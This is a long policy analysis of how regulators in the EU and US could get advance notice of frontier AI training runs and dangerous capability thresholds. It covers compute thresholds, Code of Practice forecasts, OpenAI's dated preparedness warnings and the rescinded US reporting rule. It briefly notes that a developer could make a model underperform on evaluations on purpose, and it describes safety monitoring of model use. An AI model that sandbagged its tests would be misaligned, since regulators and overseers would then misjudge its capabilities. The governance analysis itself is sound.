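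Developers can also have a model work longer on each question, by writing out its reasoning or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Erben and colleagues consider this outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers because it happens after the model is released, and would count it only when it forms part of training. This does not answer the critics' point, since the capability exists whoever pays for the computation, though it may be a sensible way to divide responsibility.

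Better algorithms make training more efficient for every model at once, so a given capability takes less compute and developers can build more capable models with just under 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues add that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly and that measuring efficiency at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive, so regulators may not know how much the capability attainable below the threshold has changed. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another of the six studies, notes that the threshold also fails to account for data quality. Two models can use the same number of operations and differ greatly because one had better data.

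### Why regulators still count compute

The usual reply, given by Heim and Koessler, is that developers can estimate compute before training and that a threshold need only identify models for closer study. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal analysis, also treats the threshold as a trigger for reporting and evaluation. Even *The Limits of Thresholds*, a critical primer by the AI developer Cohere, grants that compute can help people compare models early in development.

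Hobbhahn and colleagues would instead run each model on a set of benchmarks and combine the scores by principal component analysis, a statistical method that replaces many related measurements with a few composite ones. In earlier research that they cite, three composites accounted for 97% of the variation in capability between models. A model would count as highly capable if its weighted score reached that of a reference model, for which they use OpenAI's GPT-4o. This measures capability far more directly than an operation count does. However, it requires a model that is at least partly trained, so a regulator could not use it before training begins, and a company could make its model underperform on purpose. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, also from the Joint Research Centre's collection, proposes adding safety tests to capability tests, but these need a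 trained model too.

Erben and colleagues also answer Hooker, a researcher who argued in 2024 that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that compute thresholds therefore miss real risks. They reply that the Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold, so the threshold need not catch everything. This is a fair defence of the Act's overall coverage, but designation does little to provide advance notice, because the Commission can hardly designate a model for its capabilities before anyone knows what they are.

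How early a company knows how much compute it will use is also less clear than the reply suggests. Erben and colleagues describe a planning stage 3 to 12 months before training, when the total is still highly uncertain, and experiments with small models 2 to 6 weeks before. They propose that the company notify when it commits its resources to pre-training. They put this at typically three to four weeks before the run in their summary, but at a few days to two weeks before in a later table. They had little public information to work from. They also note that a notice this early may be of limited use for assessing risk, because the company has not yet trained the model.

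### The estimate that signatories must give

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act is vague about how. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* supplies the detail. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires each signatory to adopt a framework, a document describing how it will manage its models' risks.

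The framework divides risks into systemic risk tiers. Under Measure 4.1, a company must define these tiers by capability, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company may use other criteria for some risks, but not for the four that the Code specifies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists these as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

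Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires the company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it "reasonably" foresees having a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier" its current models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

The wording refers to when the company will "have" such a model, which may be months before release. Read literally, it also covers a model trained with very little compute, including the small model that learned from Heron. One phrase is awkward, because a model could exceed one tier's requirements without reaching the next tier. METR takes the natural reading, that the company should estimate when it will reach a higher tier.

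An estimate might use METR's template, whose tier for cyber offence begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose that in January Heron's developer adopts this tier and its best existing model manages two-hour challenges, so the length must double twice. If it has doubled every four to eight months so far, the model would reach the tier in 8 to 16 months, between September and the following May. The developer would have to disclose its assumptions that the trend will continue and that the challenges resemble real break-ins.

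A probability distribution would be more useful to the AI Office than a range of 8 to 16 months. The developer might put the chance of reaching the tier at 10% within 6 months, 50% within 12 and 90% within 24. An official deciding whether to hire network specialists now would want to know about the 10% chance, which the range leaves out.

Other parts of the Code support the forecast. Measure 1.1(2)(b) requires the framework to describe the safety and security measures that each tier would call for, so an estimated date also serves as a deadline for having them ready. Measure 3.1 lists forecasting trends in algorithms, compute and data as one way to gather information about a risk. Measure 3.5 requires "best efforts" to collect information relevant to the timelines by monitoring models already on the market.

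The chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and models still usually fall into that class because their training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A new company with a highly capable model trained on 2 × 10^24 FLOP does not have to submit a notice or a forecast unless the Commission designates the model or the company volunteers. The forecasts therefore mainly help the AI Office understand companies it already knows about.

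### From the notice to the forecast

A signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission under Article 52, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. It must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework within five business days of confirming it. The table applies these rules to Heron, assuming that Heron is the company's first model with systemic risk and that the company uses all the time allowed. The table gives two notice dates because there are two readings of when a provider "knows" that its model will cross the threshold.

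| Step | If the developer notifies on 15 March | If it notifies on 14 May |
|---|---|---|
| Developer confirms its framework | 12 April | 11 June |
| AI Office has access to it | About 19 April | About 18 June |
| Heron crosses 10^25 FLOP | 24 May | 24 May |
| Developer releases Heron | 1 September | 1 September |
| Next framework assessment, at the latest | 1 September of the next year | 1 September of the next year |

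On the first timetable, the AI Office can read the forecast about five weeks before Heron crosses the threshold. On the second, it cannot read the forecast until more than three weeks after the crossing, when much of Heron's training is over. The deadline of two weeks before release makes no difference here, because it would not fall until 18 August. It matters only when the release comes less than six weeks after the notice.

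According to The Decoder, an earlier draft of the Code would have required companies to report a model with systemic risk two weeks before training began. Heron's developer would have had to report by 17 April, regardless of what it claimed to have known and when. Even a company with 100,000 chips, which can cross the threshold 2.9 days into training, would have had to report about 17 days before crossing it. The final text instead relies on the Article 52 notice, and it is uncertain when that notice is due.

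A company with an existing framework need not write a new one for each model, but it must keep the framework up to date. Under Measure 1.3, it must assess the framework every 12 months from placing the model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate, for example because a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop, release and use its models over the next 12 months. The company must send any update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, with a log of what changed and why, so an official could see how the company's estimates changed between versions.

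The Code also requires a shorter forecast in the model report that each signatory sends the AI Office before release. Under Measure 7.3, the report must describe in general terms how the signatory intends to develop the model further over the next six months. It must also cover how the capabilities of future versions and more advanced models may differ, and any new safeguards planned for them.

### Pooled forecasts

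Measure 1.1 allows a company to draw on forecasts and surveys produced with other providers. Rivals can learn a good deal about a company's research from an honest estimate of when it will reach the next tier, so an anonymous figure is easier to share. Pooling these estimates could also improve them, since one company's optimism may offset another's caution.

The Signatory Taskforce, in which signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the Code, discussed pooled, anonymised forecasts on 27 March 2026. It is unclear what the AI Office has decided since. The taskforce next met on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a short summary of that meeting, describes sessions on monitoring models after release and on copyright. It does not mention forecasts, but they may have been raised and left out of the summary.

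That meeting did cover "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider going further because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Such clauses make a forecast less informative because, even if the estimated date held, the AI Office could no longer assume that the model would have the safeguards promised for that tier.

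Pooling has a cost for the regulator, which needs to know when the first company will reach a tier. Suppose five companies each put their own chance of doing so within six months at 20%. The pooled average is 20%, which sounds reassuring. If their prospects were independent, the chance that at least one of them gets there would be

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

The true figure is probably lower, because the companies use similar chips and methods and tend to succeed or stall together, but it cannot be below 20%. An AI Office that received only the average could badly underestimate how soon it would have to act, and it would not know which company to contact.

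Anonymity may give companies little protection in any case. In a statement that appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Code's chairs said they had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. In a group that small, people in the industry could probably guess who had submitted the earliest date. It would be better for companies to publish the pooled distribution and give their individual estimates in confidence to the AI Office, which is already entitled to see them under Measure 1.4.

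### What the public can see

Outsiders have difficulty checking how companies carry out Measure 1.1(2)(c). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with five companies' published frameworks as they stood in November 2025. OpenAI's dated from April and Anthropic's from May, before the Code was final, so neither company wrote that version to satisfy the final text. Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's were dated between July and September.

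Even a company that writes its framework for the Code does not have to publish all of it. The AI Office is entitled to an unredacted copy, which implies that other readers may get a redacted one, and a forecast of dangerous capabilities is an obvious thing to redact. If a published framework contains no dates, the company may still have given the AI Office a careful estimate.

METR's template, written for a hypothetical developer, gives the clearest public indication of what belongs in a framework. According to its summary, the framework "Estimates when we may reach higher risk tiers", and the document has a section for these estimates. Heron's developer could use that section to give its range of 8 to 16 months, the two-hour starting point and the doubling rate, all of which an official could check against later models. If it wrote instead that it expects to reach the next tier "in the coming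 years", that would arguably be a time range too, but no official could plan around it, and the company would have trouble showing that it had justified the estimate as the Code requires.

### What happens if the estimate is wrong

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance in other ways. A company that does not sign must still give the Article 52 notice and manage systemic risk, but it has not committed to making forecasts. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

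A signatory does not break the Code merely because its estimate turns out wrong. It promised to report what it could reasonably foresee, and under the recitals the AI Office will treat information about future developments as "subject to change". This seems right, because companies that faced fines for missing their dates would submit ranges too wide to be useful. Omitting the estimate or its justification would be a failure to follow the Code, and submitting an estimate the company knew to be false would presumably be worse than submitting none. A company that omitted either the estimate or its justification could no longer rely on full adherence to show compliance, and would have to satisfy the Commission by other means.

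The more serious limitation is that the estimate covers the developer's models in general. The developer need not name the model that will reach the next tier, and the Code's framework measures do not require a separate alert when that model is close. Under Measure 4.2, a developer that can foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable must take steps to keep them acceptable before going any further, but it need not tell the AI Office that it has begun.

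Heron's developer estimated in January that none of its models would reach the next cyber tier before September. In March its researchers tested small versions of Heron and concluded that the full model would reach that tier, perhaps as early as July. The January estimate is now out of date, and the developer should reassess its framework and revise the estimate. The Code sets no deadline in days for the reassessment, but an update should follow it without undue delay. Once the developer confirms the updated framework, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. The developer should explain in the change log why the estimate changed, but the new estimate need not mention Heron.

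## How far ahead capability thresholds have been foreseen

The estimates that companies give the AI Office under the Code of Practice are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with what happened later. But since 2025 OpenAI has repeatedly warned the public that its models were approaching dangerous levels of capability, and has then announced when it considered a model to have reached one. Both are dated, so outsiders can count the days between a warning and the announcement that followed.

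### OpenAI's two levels

The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on models that could contribute to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of such harm. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines both levels for three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. The definitions for the first two areas are roughly as follows.

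| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering or synthesis process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or plans and executes a new kind of attack from a general goal |

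OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model classified as High. For a model classified as Critical, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends a classification, and the company's leaders decide.

Under the framework, OpenAI also commits to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, and to treat models "forecasted to reach" Critical with extreme caution. It promises to publish its findings for major deployments, but does not promise to tell a government when it expects a model to cross a threshold.

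### Biology, 2025

OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (25 February 2025) describes the tests and safeguards for a web research tool. OpenAI rated the tool's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as Medium, a level it has since abolished. It also wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon.

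The next warning was more definite. On 18 June, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that the company had some successors of its o3 model in mind but gave no time frame. On 17 July, 29 days after the warning, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) places in the same family as o3. The company treated the model as High without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and NTI's *Risky Business* praised it for this precaution.

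OpenAI spent those 29 days mostly testing and extending safeguards that already existed. By June it had put first versions of them into o3, which was still below the High threshold. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it monitored use automatically and suspended abusive accounts. Outside specialists were trying to break these safeguards. The company runs biology evaluations while it trains its models, so when it published the warning it may well have had early results for ChatGPT agent or something close to it.

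OpenAI named two government institutes that test AI models, the American CAISI and the British AISI, as partners. It did not say whether it had told either of them which model would reach High, or when.

### Cybersecurity, 2025–26

In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (18 November 2025), OpenAI judged the programming model to be below its High threshold for cybersecurity but expected models to cross it "in the near future". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended harder tests and faster investment in safeguards, and suggested exploring other ways to evaluate cyber harm.

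On 10 December, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. The text describes work with other developers and a planned council of security practitioners, but it mentions no government agency. OpenAI shared the warning first with a news outlet, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The next programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, again fell short of High, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card*. On 23 January, chief executive Sam Altman posted that the company would reach High "soon", according to HackerNoob.tips (2026), a minor security site.

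The model came 13 days later. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) of 5 February, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but the model had met all of its "canary thresholds", test scores chosen to show that a model might have reached it. Altman was less careful and called it the first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026). Irregular, a security company that tested the model, calls the High label a "conservative deployment posture" in its *Model Evaluation* and notes that the model completed none of the scenarios in one of its harder tests.

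OpenAI appears to have used the interval, 79 days counting from the November card, to work on safeguards. It says they took months of work across the company. They included a two-stage monitor for conversations, a running record of each account's risky behaviour, and a programme, announced in December as coming soon, that gave verified security professionals wider access.

The test scores show how hard it would have been to predict when a model would cross the threshold. OpenAI tests whether its models can break into 15 simulated networks, and counts a network as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9, GPT-5.2-Codex 8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 12. Anyone extrapolating from the first two results would not have expected a model to cross the threshold in February. On a second test, which covers flaws in web applications, the score rose only from 87% to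 90%, and on a third it did not rise at all.

In November, the outside tester Irregular had found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less so. It solved 9 of 17 medium challenges, compared with 11 for GPT-5, and none of the 6 hard ones, compared with 1. On OpenAI's own hacking challenges, the score rose from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Irregular had not made full use of a feature that lets the model work for longer, which may explain much of the difference between the two sets of results. The November warning turned out to be right, but an official who had received both results with it would have had good reason to doubt it.

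The meaning of High also changed slightly between the documents. Under the framework, a model has to remove bottlenecks, for instance by automating attacks, while under the December post it only has to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which is probably easier. A legal duty would need to use the same definition for forecasting when a model will cross the threshold and for deciding whether it has.

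### Astra, August 2026

The third warning concerned a particular model, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, based on evaluations run over the previous few days and on expert assessments. It did not mention any earlier forecast that Astra would reach that level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classed the model as Critical.

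In those 25 days, OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all use of the model with tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it estimated that its expanded monitoring took roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Some of these changes were also a response to the July breach of the AI company Hugging Face.

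Meanwhile, Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but its evaluators worried that it had seen some of the material in training. They built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then had the model attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

OpenAI said on 7 August that it "will work with relevant government agencies" to test Astra. This statement does not show whether any agency heard about the result before the public did. A notice under EU law would have been confidential anyway.

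Astra existed and had produced the scores by 7 August, so the 25 days were early notice of a test result rather than real lead time. In February, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. By the same standard, Astra had reached Critical by 7 August, and the public had no advance notice.

OpenAI seems to have expected more time. In the 2025 framework, it wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical and would halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. On 18 August 2026, it was still promising to revise the framework. Some Astra training and evaluation was continuing under the new controls, while other work remained paused.

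| Date of warning | What OpenAI expected | Date of classification | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | Models will soon cross High in biology | 17 July 2025 | 142 |
| 18 June 2025 | Upcoming models will reach High in biology | 17 July 2025 | 29 |
| 18 November 2025 | Models will cross High in cybersecurity in the near future | 5 February 2026 | 79 |
| 10 December 2025 | Each new model could reach High in cybersecurity | 5 February 2026 | 57 |
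| 23 January 2026 | OpenAI will reach High in cybersecurity soon | 5 February 2026 | 13 |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra may already be at Critical in cybersecurity | 1 September 2026 | 25 |

The last column overstates every lead time, because a model has its capabilities before the company announces a classification. In the two High cases, the announcement came at launch, probably weeks after the tests that led to the classification.

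### How accurate forecasts of capability have been

None of these warnings included a date or a probability, so they cannot be scored as forecasts usually are. A tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022 provides better evidence on accuracy. Its participants were superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier contests) and experts in the relevant fields. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute compared their answers with what happened. Four questions concerned AI: the best scores on three benchmarks by mid-2025, and whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

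On average, the superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad question, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups expected slower progress. Four questions are a small sample, and the errors are related, because underestimating the general pace of progress would make all four forecasts wrong. The participants also made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released and without inside information from any laboratory. A developer forecasting its own next model a few months ahead should do much better.

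A larger model's benchmark scores are easier to predict for a broad collection of tasks than for a single task. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) used data from eleven model families to predict the scores of larger models from those of smaller ones. When the larger model used ten times as much compute, the predictions missed by an average of 6 percentage points for a broad collection of hard tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing results and found that scores improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases.

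Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it scores 60% on some test, and predicts 50% for its next model. If errors follow a normal distribution and are as often too high as too low, an average miss of 6 points leaves about a 9% chance that the model reaches 60%. With an average miss of 18 points, the chance is about 33%. Breaking into a well-defended network is more like a single task than a broad collection, so the larger error is probably more relevant. Under a rule that required notice only when a crossing was more likely than not, the developer would send no notice in such a case, even though the model would cross the threshold about one time in three.

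Even tests of a finished model can underestimate its capabilities. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out what a model can do. A developer that relies on an underestimate will notify authorities late.

### Whether the warnings amount to notice

One can read this record as proof that developers can give notice before a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI warned the public before each of the two High classifications, its warnings came true within five months, and it used the time to prepare. It also avoided having to determine exactly when a model acquires a skill by acting once it could no longer rule the skill out, and a law could use the same test.

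The record is less useful as a guide to what a regulator would receive. OpenAI chose when to speak, in what words and to whom, and it gave the least notice of the most dangerous of the three crossings. Phrases such as "in the near future" would have been correct whether the model launched in two months or in ten. OpenAI also warned that models might soon reach High, and its precautionary standard let it fulfil that warning by classing a model as High because it might have reached that level. The company set the thresholds, issued the warnings, ran most of the tests and announced the results itself.

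Failures to foresee a threshold crossing may also stay hidden. OpenAI's promise to publish applies to major deployments, so the public may never learn that an unreleased model crossed a threshold, or that nobody had warned of it. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named played a key role in the Hugging Face breach, and the company has since deactivated it. Outsiders cannot tell whether that model was at High or Critical, or whether anyone at OpenAI had forecast that it would be.

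The sceptical reading therefore fits the evidence better, at least on how much warning to expect. But the difficulty is mostly in forecasting, and a duty to notify need not depend on a good forecast. In two of the three sequences, OpenAI has described a definite internal step that could have triggered a legal duty to notify. These steps were the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on preparing for High, reported in November 2025, and the conclusion about Astra on the night before 7 August. A duty to report such steps within a day or two would have given an authority up to 79 days' lead time in the first case and none in the second, though the authority would still have learned of Astra before OpenAI had finished testing it and well before anyone outside the company could use it. The duty would have to cover models that a developer never intends to release, since nobody else is likely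 to report those.

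## The US federal scheme for reporting planned training runs

OpenAI could choose when to warn the public because no federal law required it to warn anyone. The United States had earlier come close to a standing duty of advance notice, with an earlier trigger than the EU's. Executive Order 14110, signed by President Joe Biden on 30 October 2023, directed the Department of Commerce to require companies to report plans to train very large models. The department surveyed companies once and then proposed a permanent rule. But President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

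### Who had to report

Section 4.2(a) of the order covered companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or "demonstrating an intent to develop" them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), repeats the order's definition. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data, works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model still meets the definition if it has safeguards that stop users from reaching the dangerous capability.

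The same section covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, meaning many machines networked together. They had to report where the cluster was and how much computing power it had.

A company that only intends to build a model can't yet show how well the model performs at dangerous tasks. The order therefore set thresholds for computing power, which applied until the department set its own. For models, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For clusters, it was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. Under a related provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies, the machines had to be in a single data centre, with links of over 100 gigabits a second (Federal Register, 2023).

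At 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Heron would have been well below the US threshold for models, although its developer must give notice in the EU. The cluster threshold corresponds to about 101,000 H100 chips, ten times as many as Heron's developer uses. At 50% utilisation, such a cluster would take 23 days to perform 10^26 operations.

Section 4.2 relied mainly on the Defense Production Act for its legal authority. The law firm Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) describes the Act as a Korean War-era law. Among other things, it lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defence, which is why the scheme took the form of a survey. The proposed rule would not have allowed the Bureau, an agency of the Commerce Department, to delay or forbid a training run.

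### The rule proposed in September 2024

On 26 January 2024, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. On 11 September, it proposed replacing this single survey with quarterly reports.

A company would have had to notify the Bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. The same duty would have applied to acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second and networking above 300 gigabits a second. The cluster definition was no longer limited to a single data centre, so a company could not have avoided it by spreading linked machines over several sites.

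The company first sent an email identifying its current and planned activities, which was due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October. The Bureau then sent questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. The company had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. The questions had to cover planned training and the security around it, who owned and held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour. The Bureau would have learned much more than the AI Office learns from an Article 52 notice.

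After its last reportable activity, a company had to confirm by email in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. Missing a confirmation would have put the company in breach and given the Bureau a reason to contact it. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement. However, the requirement applied only to companies that had already notified the Bureau, so a company could leave its first planned large run unreported without the Bureau noticing.

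The proposal has three drafting problems. The Bureau intended it for dual-use foundation models, but the operative text covers "any AI model training run" above the threshold, which would include a large enough weather model. The text also does not define "plans", so it is unclear whether a budget line would count or only a decision by the board. Finally, the threshold applies to each run, whereas the EU adds up all the compute that goes into a model. A company that pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tuned it with 2 × 10^25 could argue that it had conducted two runs, neither of which needed reporting.

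The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the duty would have applied mainly to planned training runs.

### Working the calendar

Suppose Heron's developer plans to train a successor, Heron 2, on 100,000 H100 chips for 60 days. At 50% utilisation, the run would use about 2.6 × 10^26 operations and cross the US threshold on its 24th day.

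If the board has approved the run by 15 April and set the start for 15 September, the developer must include it in the notice due on 15 April, which covers everything planned until 15 October. The Bureau so learns of the run five months before it starts. If the Bureau sends its questions promptly, it has the answers by mid-May.

If the board instead approves the run a day later, on 16 April, and training begins on 1 July, the April notice does not have to mention the run. The next notice is not due until 15 July, so the Bureau first hears of the run 90 days after the decision and two weeks after training has started. That is still nine days before the model crosses the threshold, but the answers about security and testing may not arrive until 14 August, three weeks after the crossing. With 400,000 chips, Heron 2 would cross the threshold on 6 July, before the Bureau received even the first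 email.

How often would this happen? If a company is equally likely to approve a run on any day of a 91-day quarter, and training starts g days after approval, the chance that training starts before the next notice is due is

(91 − g) ÷ 91

The chance is 16% for a gap of 76 days, as between 16 April and 1 July, 34% for 60 days, and 67% for 30 days. A company that always plans at least six months ahead would give between three and six months' notice before training. Quarterly reporting therefore works well for companies that plan months ahead, but badly for those that already have the chips and can start within weeks.

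The cluster duty might have helped here, because a company that has to build its cluster first would report that plan too, perhaps well before it decides what to train. But a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips falls just under the threshold, with a combined peak of 9.89 × 10^19 operations a second, and a company that already owns a cluster can start a new run without acquiring anything.

Most of the gap would close under an event-based deadline that required the developer to notify authorities within 14 days of approving a run, and no later than the day before training. The table gives the lead time before Heron 2 crosses the threshold under each deadline.

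| Approval | Start of training | Crossing | Quarterly notice | Event-based notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 15 September | 8 October | 15 April (176 days) | 29 April (162 days) |
| 16 April | 1 July | 24 July | 15 July (9 days) | 30 April (85 days) |
| 25 June | 1 July | 24 July | 15 July (9 days) | 30 June (24 days) |

A quarterly notice would come before one triggered by approval of a training run only when the approval falls just before a reporting date. The EU's two-week deadline also runs from an event, but the date a provider learned of a threshold crossing is harder to establish than the date a board approved a run. A US rule based on approval would need to define the term so that a company could not avoid the duty by calling its decision provisional. The obvious definition is the first commitment of money or chips to the run.

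The Bureau preferred fixed dates because they help companies plan and reduce their workload, and it invited suggestions for other schedules. A rule could also combine both kinds of deadline, requiring a short notice after each approval and a quarterly report to record changes.

### Burden, legal authority and confidentiality

The Bureau took comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. US agencies normally respond to comments when they publish a final rule, but the Bureau does not appear to have published one. Its published case for the rule is therefore the one in the proposal.

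The Bureau estimated that reporting would take all companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months of one employee's time. The estimate may be low if the follow-up questions were detailed, but even several times as many hours would cost little compared with a training run of this size. The Bureau described all the companies as "well-resourced technology companies". It expected to update the thresholds as the technology advanced.

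The objection on legal authority was more serious. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argued that important parts of the order went beyond the Defense Production Act. It said the Act defines national defence narrowly, and that earlier presidents had used it for shortages and production crises involving physical goods, whereas Biden was using it to regulate AI.

The Bureau answered this kind of objection in its proposal. It pointed out that the Act defines national defence to include military production, homeland security and directly related activities, and expressly allows studies of industrial capability. It wrote that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and radar already used AI, so the government needed to know which companies were developing advanced models and whether the armed forces could rely on them. It defended the questions about dangerous capabilities by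 saying that the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use the same models.

The Bureau's argument seems strongest for the requirement to give notice of planned training runs. Industrial surveys are used to find out how many companies plan to build something and when. Requiring companies to report safety test results every quarter looks more like regulation, although the Act's wording on information is broad enough that a court might have allowed it. A rule that covered only plans would have been easier to defend, but it would have given officials less information to prepare with.

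The Bureau acknowledged that confidentiality was a problem, calling the information "extremely sensitive" and asking how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defence. This protects a company against disclosure to its competitors, but not against theft. A foreign intelligence service would be interested in when a company will train its next model and on what cluster, and the Bureau would have collected emails containing those details from every leading American developer in one place. The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about the voluntary scheme that Trump created in 2026. The risk would be lower if the notice were short and the details of security measures stayed at the company for officials to inspect.

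### What happened to the rule

AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Trump rescinded the executive order behind it nine weeks later, so the rule lost its main purpose whether or not the Bureau ever formally withdrew it.

The rescission did not repeal the Defense Production Act. The Bureau had also cited a 2012 order as the source of its delegated power to run surveys. A later president could therefore probably restart the reports without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the relevant powers in force. But companies would know that the next president could end them just as quickly.

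### Voluntary arrangements since 2025

The Trump administration has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The instruction does not specify what companies would report or when.

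The 30-day access period in Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, applies to "covered frontier models", which the government defines by cyber capability. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury and two security agencies were to set the threshold through a classified benchmarking process, and developers could ask the government whether a model met it. Because developers may not be allowed to see the threshold, they cannot easily forecast when a model will cross it. The Congressional Research Service says that major developers may also decline to take part.

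On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported terms do not include notifying the government of planned training. An external auditor might well learn of such plans, but would have no evident duty to report them to the government.

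### Bills in Congress

None of the bills that would impose mandatory duties had become law as of late November 2026, according to a survey in *United States* by Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer. Under most of the proposals, the duties would apply later than under the Bureau's rule.

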